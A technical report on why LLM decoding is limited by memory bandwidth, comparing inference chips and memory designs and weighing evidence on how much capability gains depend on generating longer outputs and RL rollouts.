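Memory and arithmetic take equal time at about 970 users, and above that number arithmetic is the limit. At 970 users, speculation leaves the step time at 1.8 milliseconds but raises output from one token per user to 2.7, if 75% of the guesses are right. With many more users, the advantage shrinks to about 1.4 times.

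The crossover depends on the guesses taking no time to produce, the chip reading each cache once for all four tokens, attention using 8-bit arithmetic, and the rack reaching its data-sheet speeds. If attention needs 16-bit arithmetic, the crossover falls to about 360 users. If the rack reaches only the 65% of arithmetic speed and 30% of bandwidth that Epoch AI fitted, each user adds 3.3 microseconds of reading and 2.9 of arithmetic, so memory remains the limit at any batch size. With both changes, the crossover is at about 1,500 users. Speculation therefore brings long reasoning close to the balance point, but software details determine whether it crosses that point.

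Text diffusion models would shift the balance further toward arithmetic, because they process every token again each time they refine a draft. If a model wrote 32 tokens in eight passes, it would read its weights once for every four tokens but process each token eight times. The large models that Quilici and colleagues benchmark, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all decode one token at a time.

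### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Chip design offers other remedies. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) measured four H100 GPUs running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for 32 users. The GPUs drew 90% of their maximum power during prefill but only 34% during decode, when they reached 32% of their peak bandwidth.

A provider can run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, and size and configure each group for its own work. The prefill group sends each finished cache to the decode group. Both groups usually use the same type of GPU.

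Nvidia planned to go further with Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill only. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) describe it in *Another Giant Leap* as favoring arithmetic over memory bandwidth. Three months after announcing the chip, Nvidia made a $20 billion deal for the technology of Groq, whose chips specialize in fast decode. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, Nvidia dropped Rubin CPX from its roadmap because of that deal.

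OpenAI chose a single chip design for both prefill and decode. Its Jalapeño chip, developed with Broadcom, has 15.4 TB/s of HBM bandwidth, nearly twice that of a B200. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, explain that the mix of input, cached input and output keeps changing, so a fixed division between prefill chips and decode chips could become inefficient. The newest version performs 13.4 PFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers, or about 870 operations per byte of bandwidth, compared with 1,250 for a GB200. It therefore has more bandwidth relative to arithmetic than Nvidia's chip, but still enough arithmetic capacity for prefill.

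The first results appeared in August 2026, in OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and no speculative decoding on either system, the fastest speeds and the highest throughput compare as follows:

| Model | Jalapeño, tokens per second for one user | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's peak throughput per watt, relative to Nvidia |
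|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1,459 | 535 (GB200) | 1.9 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 700 | 169 (GB300) | 1.7 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | 694 | 182 (GB300) | 1.5 times |

On the two larger models, speed for one user rose about fourfold, twice the increase in bandwidth per chip. Shorter delays probably explain part of the difference. Each group of cores has its own nearby portion of HBM, and the software keeps the whole decode loop on the chip to avoid launch delays.

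These results warrant some caution. OpenAI supplied the numbers, although SemiAnalysis watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab, and the efficiency figures use the chips' rated power instead of measured power. The tests did not include long agent sessions. Jalapeño also uses HBM4, the same new generation of memory as Rubin, so Blackwell is a weak baseline. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño had higher throughput per megawatt than Rubin did in its July results and about equal throughput per dollar, even though only Rubin used speculative decoding.

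OpenAI planned to start deploying the chip by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of it late in the year.

### Keeping the model on the chip

The fastest memory is SRAM, which sits on the processor. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack has 256 chips with about 500 MB of SRAM each and no HBM. Together the chips can read 40,000 TB/s, about 70 times as much as the rack of 72 GB200s. The LPX rack can perform about 8 operations for each byte it reads, so decode can use its arithmetic units much more fully. Tom's Hardware reported in August that the LPX rack was already in production.

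In the first outside benchmark, the rack generated 3,431 tokens per second running Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of text, compared with 870 for the fastest public service. The comparison favored Nvidia because its private system handled one request at a time, while many customers shared the public services. Even so, that speed is well beyond what HBM-based systems offer for a model of that size.

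The problem is capacity, because the rack holds only 128 GB, less than half as much as one Rubin GPU. Gemma is a convenient choice because its weights fit on about 62 chips at 8 bits, and its sliding windows keep the cache small. Kimi K2.6 would need four racks for its weights alone, and Kimi K3 would need 12. Each 32,000-token chain on Kimi K2.6 would take up another 1 GB, or two chips.

Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, has the same difficulty. Adiletta and colleagues write that a 70-billion-parameter model needs four of its wafers. Ma and Patterson point out that Cerebras and Groq originally used only SRAM but had to add external memory as models grew too large for it.

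Combining SRAM chips with GPUs could reduce the problem. Tschand and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, propose splitting the work of decode by whether its memory use grows with the text. GPUs would handle the ordinary attention layers and index scans, whose caches grow. SRAM chips would handle the feed-forward networks and the parts of attention that read a fixed amount. In models with linear or sliding-window attention, several layers in a row can run entirely in SRAM, so fewer transfers between the chips are needed.

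They tested the idea on eight B200s, some of them modified to imitate SRAM chips, and estimated that it produced 31 to 56% more tokens per joule than the best GPU-only setup. Their model of Rubin GPUs paired with LPX chips predicts top speeds 1.2 to 1.5 times as high. Neither result comes from the actual combination of chips.

### Memory with a different balance

Adiletta and colleagues want to keep external memory but make each stack much smaller. A provider that spreads a model over many HBM stacks to get more bandwidth also pays for capacity it doesn't need. Their proposed chip, the RPU, uses stacks of 0.77 GB with a fifth of the bandwidth of a current stack, at an estimated 35th of the cost. In simulations of Llama 3 405B, the RPU had up to 45 times lower latency than H100s with the same power limit. No one has built the RPU, and the H100 is two generations old.

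Ma and Patterson's proposal for high-bandwidth flash makes the opposite trade. It stacks flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, to get about ten times the capacity of HBM at similar bandwidth. The time needed to read a full memory once shows how differently these designs would behave:

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM on one Groq LP30 chip | 0.5 GB | 156 TB/s | 3 µs | In production |
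| RPU memory stack | 0.77 GB | 0.26 TB/s | 3 ms | Simulated |
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 29 ms | Shipping |
| High-bandwidth flash stack | 512 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 313 ms | In development |

If weights filled the flash and a large batch used every expert, the system could complete only about three decode steps per second. Flash therefore suits very large models only if each step reads a small part of them. It also wears out with repeated writing, which rules it out for a KV cache that changes with every token. Alongside ordinary HBM, it could hold weights or reference texts that rarely change, such as a large body of code.

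Ma and Patterson's other proposals place arithmetic closer to memory. Putting small processors inside the memory chips gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but software then has to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that seldom interact. Separate processors next to the memory give 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt and can work with pieces of 16 to 32 GB, so Ma and Patterson prefer them for data centers.

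One way to do this is to stack processors and memory vertically. Adding processors to the bottom layer of an HBM stack leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts the power needed to move data by a factor of two to three. A custom stack could also increase bandwidth. Heat is harder to remove from a stack, but decode needs so little arithmetic that the processors can run slowly and so produce less heat.

### Nvidia's 3% and 30-times claim

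Elmeleegy goes furthest in arguing that design matters more than memory capacity. HBM capacity per GPU rose by about 3% from Blackwell Ultra, the generation of the GB300, to Vera Rubin, while throughput per dollar on the AgentX coding sessions rose by up to 30 times. Elmeleegy credits the throughput gain to the joint design of chips, networks, storage and software.

The 3% figure leaves out the main change in memory, which is the increase in bandwidth. Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Elmeleegy also explains that extra capacity is useless once bandwidth is too low to deliver data quickly enough. The claim is therefore evidence against capacity as the limit, but it is little evidence about bandwidth.

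The 30-times figure seems to date from August 2026, when Koparkar reported up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt and up to 35 times lower cost per token for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia made the measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them.

Other comparisons show smaller gains at ordinary speeds. CoreWeave reported that, at 150 tokens per second, Rubin generated 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 system running DeepSeek-R1. Ibarra and colleagues found that the GB200 figures came from 2025 software. Against a GB300 system with July 2026 software, Rubin's lead was about twofold at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user and about fourfold at 200. Newer software and the step from GB200 to GB300 therefore account for a factor of roughly 2.5 to 5 in the tenfold result. These tests used short, single requests, and Rubin may do better with the long texts that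 agents process.

Software can make a large difference to the performance of any new chip. Shan and colleagues saw Jalapeño's throughput more than double at some speeds in less than two weeks. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes part of the gap between chip generations to how much engineering work each has received.

The November MLPerf results on Kimi K3 come closer to Nvidia's claim. Nvidia's figures work out to 28 times as many tokens per second per GPU on Rubin as on GB300. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a GPU costs $3.57 per hour for Rubin and $2.36 for GB300, so throughput per dollar was about 19 times as high on Rubin.

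A 2.8-fold increase in bandwidth can produce a ratio that large because both systems had to give each user at least 50 tokens per second. A minimum speed sets the longest acceptable step. The system first has to read the weights, and only the remaining time is available for reading users' caches. If the old system spends a share x of the step on weights, and memory is the only limit, the new one can serve

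gain in users = (2.8 − x) ÷ (1 − x)

| Share of the step spent reading weights on the old system | Gain in users from 2.8 times the bandwidth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 times |
| 50% | 4.6 times |
| 80% | 10 times |
| 94% | 31 times |

Near the old system's top speed, higher bandwidth alone could therefore produce a 30-fold gain without any improvement in software. The GB300 system was running near its top speed, with only one request per GPU. OpenAI also compared the two systems at the GB300's highest speed when it reported that Jalapeño produced 56 times as many tokens per kilowatt on Kimi K2.5.

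The MLPerf runs with equal numbers of requests avoid this effect, and in those runs Rubin's speed per user was three to five times as high. Higher bandwidth can explain a factor of up to 2.8, which leaves a factor of about 1.1 to 1.8 for faster arithmetic, faster links and better software combined. The published results don't separate those three.

Larger models can quickly cancel out such a gain. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many weights as Kimi K2.6, so reading all of them on Rubin GPUs takes about as long as reading all of K2.6's weights on the same number of GB300s.

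## How much capability gain depends on generating more tokens

The memory, arithmetic and delay views all depend on the premise that models become more capable largely by generating more text. If better training or larger models could produce the same gains without longer outputs, decoding speed would matter much less for progress.

### The evidence that started the trend

OpenAI introduced o1 with a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME against the computation it used per answer. The philosopher Toby Ord read the chart as showing that accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80% as computation increased a hundredfold, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). His reading is approximate because OpenAI left the numbers off the computation axis. Generating several answers per problem also raised accuracy. o1 solved 74% of the problems with one answer each,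 83% with a majority vote over 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, solved 12%.

A month earlier, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) had compared two models on competition mathematics questions. A small model did extra work on each question, while a model about 14 times larger answered once. Both had the same total arithmetic budget across training and use. The small model was a version of Google's PaLM 2 that the team had trained to revise its answers or check individual steps.

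The small model with extra inference did better on easy and intermediate questions. On harder ones, the result depended on how many questions the model would answer. A smaller model takes less arithmetic to train, and the fewer questions it answers, the more of the saved arithmetic each one can use. On the most difficult questions, extra inference barely helped, and training a larger model was a better use of the arithmetic. Snell and colleagues counted only arithmetic. Sadhukhan and colleagues also counted memory reads and found that longer chains are worthwhile only above a certain model size. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reports that comparisons between cheap models using more computation and stronger models answering once are still limited to narrow settings.

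*DeepSeek-R1* gives the clearest example of answer length and ability growing together. During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its answers grew steadily longer. DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, and both the score and the answer length jumped.

Longer output alone was not enough, however. When DeepSeek tried the same training on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, their answers grew longer but also repetitive, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. An ordinary model also could not catch up by writing more. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Sixteen GPT-4o attempts use about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that taking a majority vote over them hardly improved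 the results.

### What a logarithmic curve implies

o1's accuracy rose in a roughly straight line on a chart whose computation axis was logarithmic. Such a line has the form

score = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

where b is the number of points gained each time the tokens increase tenfold. By Ord's reading, b was about 30 for o1 on AIME, so each doubling added about 9 points. The next 9 points always require as many additional tokens as the model has used so far.

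Exponential improvement in hardware therefore produces only linear gains. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) cites estimates that each year computation gets about 1.4 times cheaper and better algorithms cut the amount needed by a factor of three. At 30 points per tenfold increase, cheaper computation alone would add about 4 points a year, and both together would add about 18. If the number of tokens a provider could afford doubled every two years, a hundredfold increase would take 13 years.

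The line for o1's score cannot stay straight, because a score cannot exceed 100%. The full curve is S-shaped and looks straight from about 20% to 80%. A model that simply tries a problem thousands of times and keeps any correct answer produces a curve of the same shape. Forethought therefore argues that the shape of o1's curve is little evidence of efficient reasoning. A steeper slope or a higher plateau would be better evidence of progress.

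### Where current models stop gaining

The most thorough recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than testers usually allow. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the model was told after each answer whether it was correct.

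The tests covered expert-level mathematics (FrontierMath), difficult questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam), command-line tasks (TerminalBench), software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) and medical conversations (HealthBench). The usual budgets differ greatly, so the last column converts each gain to points per tenfold increase in tokens:

| Test | Usual maximum, tokens | Tested maximum, tokens | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
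|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench came from a small increase in token budget, and all six models were still improving at the limit. All ten models in a separate set of hacking exercises were also still improving at the limit, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. But on HealthBench, every model had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

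Most failed runs ended before running out of tokens. A run ended early if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Among runs that failed even though the model had information showing its answers were wrong, 86% ended this way on FrontierMath, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro. Cheaper or faster decoding would not have helped those runs. But on TerminalBench, 39% of the failures exhausted the token budget.

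The scoring behind these curves favors longer runs in one respect, because a problem counted as solved if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most of the tests. The budgets also include input tokens, and agents use many more of these than output tokens. At *TraceLab*'s ratio of 294 input tokens to one output token, a budget of 10 million tokens would include only about 34,000 output tokens. Much of the extra work in such a run would therefore be prefill or reading from the cache.

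Forcing a model to keep reasoning after it would have stopped can lower its accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested this on mathematics problems with three small models, of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, trained on R1's outputs. In some cases, accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer. Because these models were small and were forced to continue, the result is weak evidence about a large model that has learned when to stop.

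### Fewer tokens for the same score

The number of tokens needed to reach a given score can fall quickly. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, according to Epoch AI. Despite this nearly ninefold drop in eight months, the cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were about three times as expensive.

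Developers can train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. They can also train a smaller model on a larger one's reasoning, which reduces the cost of each token rather than the number of tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. If all of that saving went into generating more tokens, and scores rose with tokens as steeply as o1's did, it would add 21 to 30 points a year, compared with the 4 points from cheaper hardware alone. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained on a larger model's outputs tend to do better on tests than on other work.

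McFadyen and colleagues found a less uniform improvement. Newer models used fewer output tokens for the problems they could solve on four of six tests, but there was no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. The models improved more consistently in how many problems they solved and how reliably they solved them. They also kept benefiting from larger budgets in cases where older models had stopped; on FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest leveled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. Better training can therefore reduce the tokens needed for problems that models could already solve, and also make it worthwhile to use more tokens on new ones.

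Newer models can also do more without writing out any reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff prevented 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, from reasoning in text before answering. They estimated how long a person would need for tasks that each model completed half the time. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. GPT-5.5 also solved half of the problems for which o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model, needed about 1,500 tokens of reasoning.

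This three-minute limit has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. The research group METR had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. Over two years, these rates correspond to roughly fourfold growth without written reasoning and sixteenfold growth with it. The two trends are based on different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't precisely measure what written reasoning adds. Ward and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

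### Separating training from longer output

Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a capabilities index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since o1 appeared, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. This comparison measures the combined effect of reasoning training and longer output, since the reasoning models have both.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tried to separate the effects of training and longer output. For OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, it first estimated how much more ordinary training computation would have produced the same improvement as reasoning. The central estimate was about 10 times as much, with a range from 1 to 100. It then compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. The newer model achieved about half of the gain without extended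 thinking, which suggested that training and longer output contributed about equally.

The newer model, however, wrote two to three times as much as the older one even without extended thinking, so the half that Epoch AI assigned to training included some benefit from longer output. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), corrected for this by drawing a line through the newer model's scores at different output lengths. He then measured how far the older model fell below the line at its own output length:

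| Test | Gain at equal length, points | Gain from longer output, points | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. The shares of the gain depend on extending a straight line to short outputs, though Ord reports that longer output also accounted for most of the gain with S-shaped curves. Both analyses assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed in detail.

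The percentages also credit training and extra tokens separately, although part of the gain comes from the two together. GPT-4o's failure to benefit from voting suggests that a model without the training would have gained much less from 30 times as many tokens. Ord's result is best understood as measuring how much performance the trained model would lose if it had to keep its answers short. This is the relevant measure for the hardware question because it shows how much the model depends on decode.

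Ord also compared the two panels of OpenAI's o1 chart. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. He concluded that matching the inference gain would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers this figure unreliable because the chart has few points and no numbers on the computation axis. It also cites a comparison in which a different learning algorithm more than doubled the slope, though at a much smaller scale.

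Longer outputs may also reflect larger tasks. If a model writes 10,000 tokens for a job that takes a person one hour and 80,000 for a job that takes eight, it uses 10,000 tokens per hour of human work in both cases. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term inference scaling for gains that come from spending more relative to the cost of human labor. The distinction matters for whether AI will remain cheaper than people, but it matters less for hardware because a provider has to generate the 80,000 tokens either way.

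### One long chain or many shorter ones

If generating more tokens does improve capability, the hardware limit depends on whether those tokens have to be generated one after another. Several attempts can run in parallel, but a single chain has to be generated in order, which allows its later parts to correct earlier ones.

Parallel attempts succeed only if at least one is right and the system can identify it. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) calls these requirements coverage and aggregation quality. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems with one attempt. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems, and a majority vote reached 86.7%, about two thirds of the possible improvement over a single attempt.

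If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single attempt has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a model needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success, and 693 if the chance is 0.1%. Parallel attempts therefore need much more computation once a model has solved the problems it finds easy. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes this as an exponential increase in computation for each additional problem solved.

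A reliable way of choosing answers is often as important as generating more tokens. OpenAI trained a version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. Choosing the submissions carefully earned 213 points, while random choices would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model needed no selection method because the contest's own checking identified the correct answers, and it scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal.

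Studies that hold the token budget constant reach different conclusions. In two of them, building on earlier attempts worked better than making separate attempts in parallel. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models on three reasoning benchmarks, and the sequential method beat parallel voting in 95.6% of the configurations. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tested competitive programming. Reinforcement learning had lengthened its model's reasoning from about 20,000 to 60,000 tokens, and the model then solved about 34% of the problems. With 160,000 tokens, repeated checking and revision raised this to about 49%, compared with 45% for parallel attempts. The best results came from running several revised chains in parallel, with up to 7.6 million tokens per problem.

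By contrast, *Does Thinking More always Help?* found that, with 16,000 tokens for each method, parallel attempts were about 22% more accurate than making a model continue. In *ParaThinker* (2025), voting could also pass the point where a single chain stopped improving, with a maximum budget of 64 chains of 32,000 tokens each, or about 2 million tokens. The results on both sides are compatible if the quality of the extra text matters more than its position. A model can use more tokens productively by checking and revising a complete answer, but if it has to continue past its natural stopping point, it may only repeat itself or abandon a correct answer.

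McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget. They counted a problem as solved if any run succeeded, which assumes a perfect checker and so favors the parallel runs:

| Test | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs take the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
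| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Parallel runs helped most on questions that the models answered without tools. On the other three tests, each run needed a long sequence of actions, and ten runs did better than one long run only near the largest budgets. The advantage of parallel runs was also smaller for newer models. Three of them, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better on FrontierMath with one long run than with ten shorter ones. This suggests that serial generation is becoming more useful, but the evidence is tentative because it comes from only 12 problems.

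Generating tokens in parallel chains requires far fewer cache reads than generating the same number in one long chain. *Kinetics* gives a cost formula in which the cache reads for a chain grow with the square of its length when the prompt is short. Splitting the same number of tokens equally among k chains therefore cuts the cache reads per chain by a factor of k² and the total by a factor of k. For example, ten chains of 10,000 tokens need about a tenth of the cache reads of one chain of 100,000.

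Parallel chains can also finish sooner than a single longer chain. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The single chain needed fewer tokens for a given accuracy, but parallel chains could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents working in parallel to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. If every agent had written 50 tokens per second without pausing, each would have produced about 16 million tokens, for a total of about 160 billion. The actual total is unknown because agents also wait for tools and for each other. It is also unclear how much each additional agent contributed,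 since OpenAI did not publish matching runs with fewer agents or less time. But because the agents finished in less than four days, the solution cannot have required a century of strictly sequential work.

### Generating rollouts for training

Reinforcement learning makes decoding part of training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts.

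Unlike generation, learning from a finished rollout lets the chip process all the tokens together, as in prefill, because they already exist. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per weight. Learning from it takes about 6, because the chip has to calculate the model's prediction and then work backward to find how each weight should change. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a method that also compares the model with an older copy of itself, which adds about 2 more. With this method, generation accounts for about a fifth of the arithmetic, but it can take most of the time if decode leaves the arithmetic units idle.

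If learning uses 40% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed and decode uses a share u, then, ignoring attention and waiting,

share of time spent generating = (2 ÷ u) ÷ (2 ÷ u + 8 ÷ 0.4)

| Share of peak arithmetic speed used in decode | Share of time spent generating | Overall speedup if decode becomes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 50% | 1.3 times |
| 5% | 67% | 1.5 times |
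| 2% | 83% | 1.7 times |

The 40% figure is an assumption, and the result also depends on the model, the number format and the length of the rollouts. The large clusters that Yuan and Long describe would be near the top of the table, using 20 to 25% of their arithmetic capacity. An H100 running 15 chains of 32,000 tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model would be at the bottom.

### Waiting for the longest rollout

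The table leaves out the time that chips spend waiting for the slowest rollouts. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens on competition problems, but R1-Zero's rollouts could reach 32,768 tokens for most of its training. If all the rollouts in a round start together, their average length is like R1's, and the longest reaches that maximum, then a rollout of average length finishes when the longest is 27% complete. The remaining rollouts speed up as the batch shrinks, but many of the chips' batch slots are empty.

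DeepSeek reduced the number of these waits by generating 8,192 rollouts at a time and dividing them among 16 training steps, so the whole run needed about 650 rounds of generation. At 50 tokens per second, with one rollout per round reaching the maximum length, those rounds would take about six days, compared with about 96 days if DeepSeek had generated new rollouts for every step. The drawback is that in the last of the 16 steps, the model trains on rollouts it generated before the previous 15 updates.

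Asynchronous training, which starts new rollouts before the slowest ones finish, reduces the waiting further but makes the age of the rollouts harder to control. A lower length limit would also shorten the wait, but the jump in R1-Zero's score when DeepSeek doubled the limit suggests that a lower one could cut off useful reasoning.

### Why larger batches help only a little

A training system can use larger batches than a live service because no customer is waiting for any one rollout. It can also start thousands of rollouts at once instead of waiting for requests to arrive. A live service that runs Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200s and guarantees 35 tokens per second can run about 6,200 chains at once, assuming 1,000 tokens of input, 32,000 of output and Epoch AI's fitted efficiencies.

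Without that guarantee, the limit is memory capacity. The rack has about 13 TB of HBM, and a half-finished chain takes up about 0.56 GB, so about 22,000 chains fit beside the weights if they are at different stages:

| | Live service | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Chains at once | 6,200 | 22,000 |
| Tokens per second, each chain | 35 | 12 |
| Tokens per second, total | 217,000 | 273,000 |
| Time for a 32,000-token chain | 15 minutes | 43 minutes |

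Running more than three times as many chains produces only about a quarter more tokens, because each chain adds its own cache reads. Arithmetic would take about a fifth of each step, so memory bandwidth would still be the limit. The larger batch also slows the longest rollouts, which delays training if it has to wait for them.

Adding hardware speeds up generation only to a limited extent. One rack could hold all 8,192 rollouts of a round like R1-Zero's, and by the same estimates it would generate about 29 tokens per second for each. Spreading the rollouts over ten racks would raise that to about 94 tokens per second, only 3.3 times as fast. Each rack would have fewer caches to read, but at every step it would still read all the weights and spend 5 milliseconds on fixed delays. To use the ten racks efficiently, a developer would need more rollouts per round, and those help only if the model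 learns more from them.

### How far decode limits the making of models

Decode can therefore limit reinforcement learning on long problems, but not the initial training on existing text, which processes many known tokens at once. Initial training still accounted for most of the training computation in early reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the ones it studied used less than 20% more training computation than their non-reasoning counterparts. Reinforcement learning may now account for a larger share, and its rollouts get longer as developers train models for longer tasks.

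Developers can also reuse generated text. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the same set of about 800,000 examples, most of them correct reasoning chains from an intermediate version of R1. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on this set solved 72.6% of AIME problems, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that went through more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning.

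Copying in this way requires little new decoding, but a stronger model must already have generated the examples. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that further advances may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, so frontier developers must generate their own long rollouts.

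## Which hardware quantity is growing slowest

Agents, long chains of thought and rollouts need more decode every year, so the hardware quantity that grows slowest is likely to become the tightest limit. On Nvidia's data-center GPUs, memory capacity has grown slowest since 2022, followed by bandwidth and then arithmetic speed. Across all AI chips shipped, total bandwidth has grown faster than total arithmetic speed, but those totals also depend on how many chips of each type customers bought.

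### On a single chip

Memory makers can speed up an HBM stack by sending more bits per second through each connection to the processor, or by adding connections. HBM4 doubled their number from 1,024 to 2,048. Capacity grows when makers stack more layers or fit more data into each one. These are the maximum specifications for one stack:

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
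| HBM | 2013 | 128 GB/s | 4 GB |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 GB/s | 8 GB |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 GB/s | 24 GB |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 24 GB |
| HBM3E | 2023 | about 1,200 GB/s | 48 GB |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | 64 GB |

Both quantities have risen 16-fold in 13 years, or about 1.5 times every two years. Actual stacks can be slower or faster than the specification. Ma and Patterson compare flash with an HBM4 stack that runs at 1.6 TB/s, while Nvidia runs each of Rubin's eight stacks at about 2.8 TB/s.

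Micron, one of the three companies that make HBM, said in August 2026 that the arithmetic speed of AI chips grows about threefold every two years, while HBM bandwidth grows less than twofold. Ma and Patterson report that over a longer period, from 2012 to 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their bandwidth 17-fold. But their speed figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use and language models don't.

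A fairer comparison for language models uses the same short number format on every chip. All four of the following GPUs can calculate in 8 bits:

| GPU | 8-bit arithmetic (PFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Capacity (GB) | Bytes per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 80 | 1.7 |
| B200 (2024) | 5.0 | 8 | 192 | 1.6 |
| B300 (2025) | 5.0 | 8 | 288 | 1.6 |
| Rubin (2026) | 16.7 | 22 | about 290 | 1.3 |
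| Growth, H100 to Rubin | 8.4 times | 6.6 times | 3.6 times | 0.8 times |

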